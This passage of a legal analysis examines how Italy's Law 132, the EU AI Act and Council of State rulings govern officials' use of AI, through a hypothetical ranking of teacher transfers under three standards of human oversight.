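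According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), a separate decree, Legislative Decree 160/2026, introduced a presumption in civil cases that a breach of the rules caused the damage. If the presumption extends to claims against public authorities, a teacher would still have to prove the breach, but would find it easier to show that the breach caused her loss.

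AgID (2026) opened a public consultation in March on draft guidelines for developing AI systems. One section covers the principles of Law 132 for developing and buying AI, including fundamental rights, transparency, proportionality and non-discrimination. Guidelines are a sensible place to settle questions the law leaves open, such as how long an official needs for each file and what record to keep of their checks.

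The AI Act's own oversight rule, also Article 14, has been slower to take effect. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, interpreting and overriding their output, and stopping them. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems for decisions on the terms of employment and on eligibility for essential public benefits, so it would probably cover a new AI system for transferring teachers.

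These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus", to make the Act's implementation more proportionate and predictable. The European Parliament settled the final text on 16 June 2026 (Parlamento europeo, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July (La Porta, 2026). The transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content kept the August date, but the high-risk duties moved to 2027 (Fabi, 2026). For now, Italian officials who use AI must look mainly to Article 14 of Italy's AI law, the GDPR and the case law.

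The courts have not yet clarified much. Judgment no. 4857, on access to suppliers' code, predates Law 132. In April 2026, Tomassi still counted the 2022 ruling on the mountain-farming subsidy among the most recent on algorithms in administrative procedure.

In no. 4857, the Council gave people weaker rights of access when software only supports a human decision. Under Article 14, AI may never do more than that, so a supplier could argue that the weaker rights apply to every AI system an authority uses. The first paragraph of Article 14 counters this argument by guaranteeing knowledge of how AI works even when it plays only a supporting role. However, it does not expressly guarantee a copy of the source code, which a teacher who suspects a programming error may need.

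### One transfer round under three standards

Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 transfer requests for 600 posts in Puglia. It ranks the teachers by points for length of service, qualifications and family circumstances. Lucia comes 640th and has to stay in Milan. She sues, and the ministry defends its procedure. It could have organised the ranking in three ways.

In the first, a deterministic program assigns fixed points, such as six for each child under seven. The ministry publishes the rule and sends everyone a provisional score. Eighty teachers object. An official reads their objections, corrects 15 scores, runs the program again and signs the list. Lucia did not object, and nobody opened her file.

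The second works the same way, except that teachers describe their family circumstances in a letter. A machine learning system reads the letters and awards up to 20 points. The official again looks only at the objections.

In the third, the system only suggests a number. Officials read all 1,000 letters, decide the points themselves and give a short reason for each score. At ten minutes a letter, this takes about 167 hours, or less than five weeks for one person. A deterministic program then sorts the list.

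| How the ministry ranks the teachers | Strict version | Council of State's conditions | Article 14 of Law 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points, with an official reviewing only objections | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Does not apply |
| AI awards the family points, with an official reviewing only objections | Unlawful | Possibly lawful, if the ministry can explain the points | Depends on the interpretation |
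| AI suggests the family points, and officials read every letter and decide | Probably lawful | Lawful if the ministry can also explain the suggestions | Lawful if teachers can learn how the AI works and trace its use |

Lucia wins the first case only under the strict version. She does not need to find a mistake under that version, because the program investigated her request and nobody considered it individually. Under the Council's conditions she would probably lose, because she could check her score and an official had the power to change it. Article 14 would not help her, because the program is not AI.

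The second case is the hardest. The strict version leads to the same result as before. Under the Council's conditions, the ministry must explain why Lucia's letter earned 11 points and a colleague's earned 14. If it can say only that the system learned from old cases, she should win. If it has a good explanation, her remaining argument is that a power to correct scores is not enough when nobody looks at most of them.

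Article 14 gives her a stronger version of that argument if it requires a person to decide. She then wins even if the ministry can explain every point, because the system gave her 11 and no official considered whether that was right. The official did sign the whole list of 1,000 names, but that does not amount to deciding what each letter is worth. If Article 14 only codifies non-exclusivity, she is in the same position as under the Council's conditions.

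In the third case, the ministry could satisfy the strict version more easily than the Council's conditions. Officials investigated and decided, so the Lazio court would have little to object to. The Council might still ask how the system arrived at its suggestions, since a number on the screen can influence the person reading the letter. Article 14 allows the suggestions, but the ministry must tell teachers about the system even though officials made the final decisions.

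Lucia might then ask for the record of suggestions and final scores. If officials had accepted 990 of the 1,000 suggestions, she could cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the system had in effect made the decision. The ministry's best defence would be its officials' written reasons, provided the officials had discussed the contents of her letter in them.
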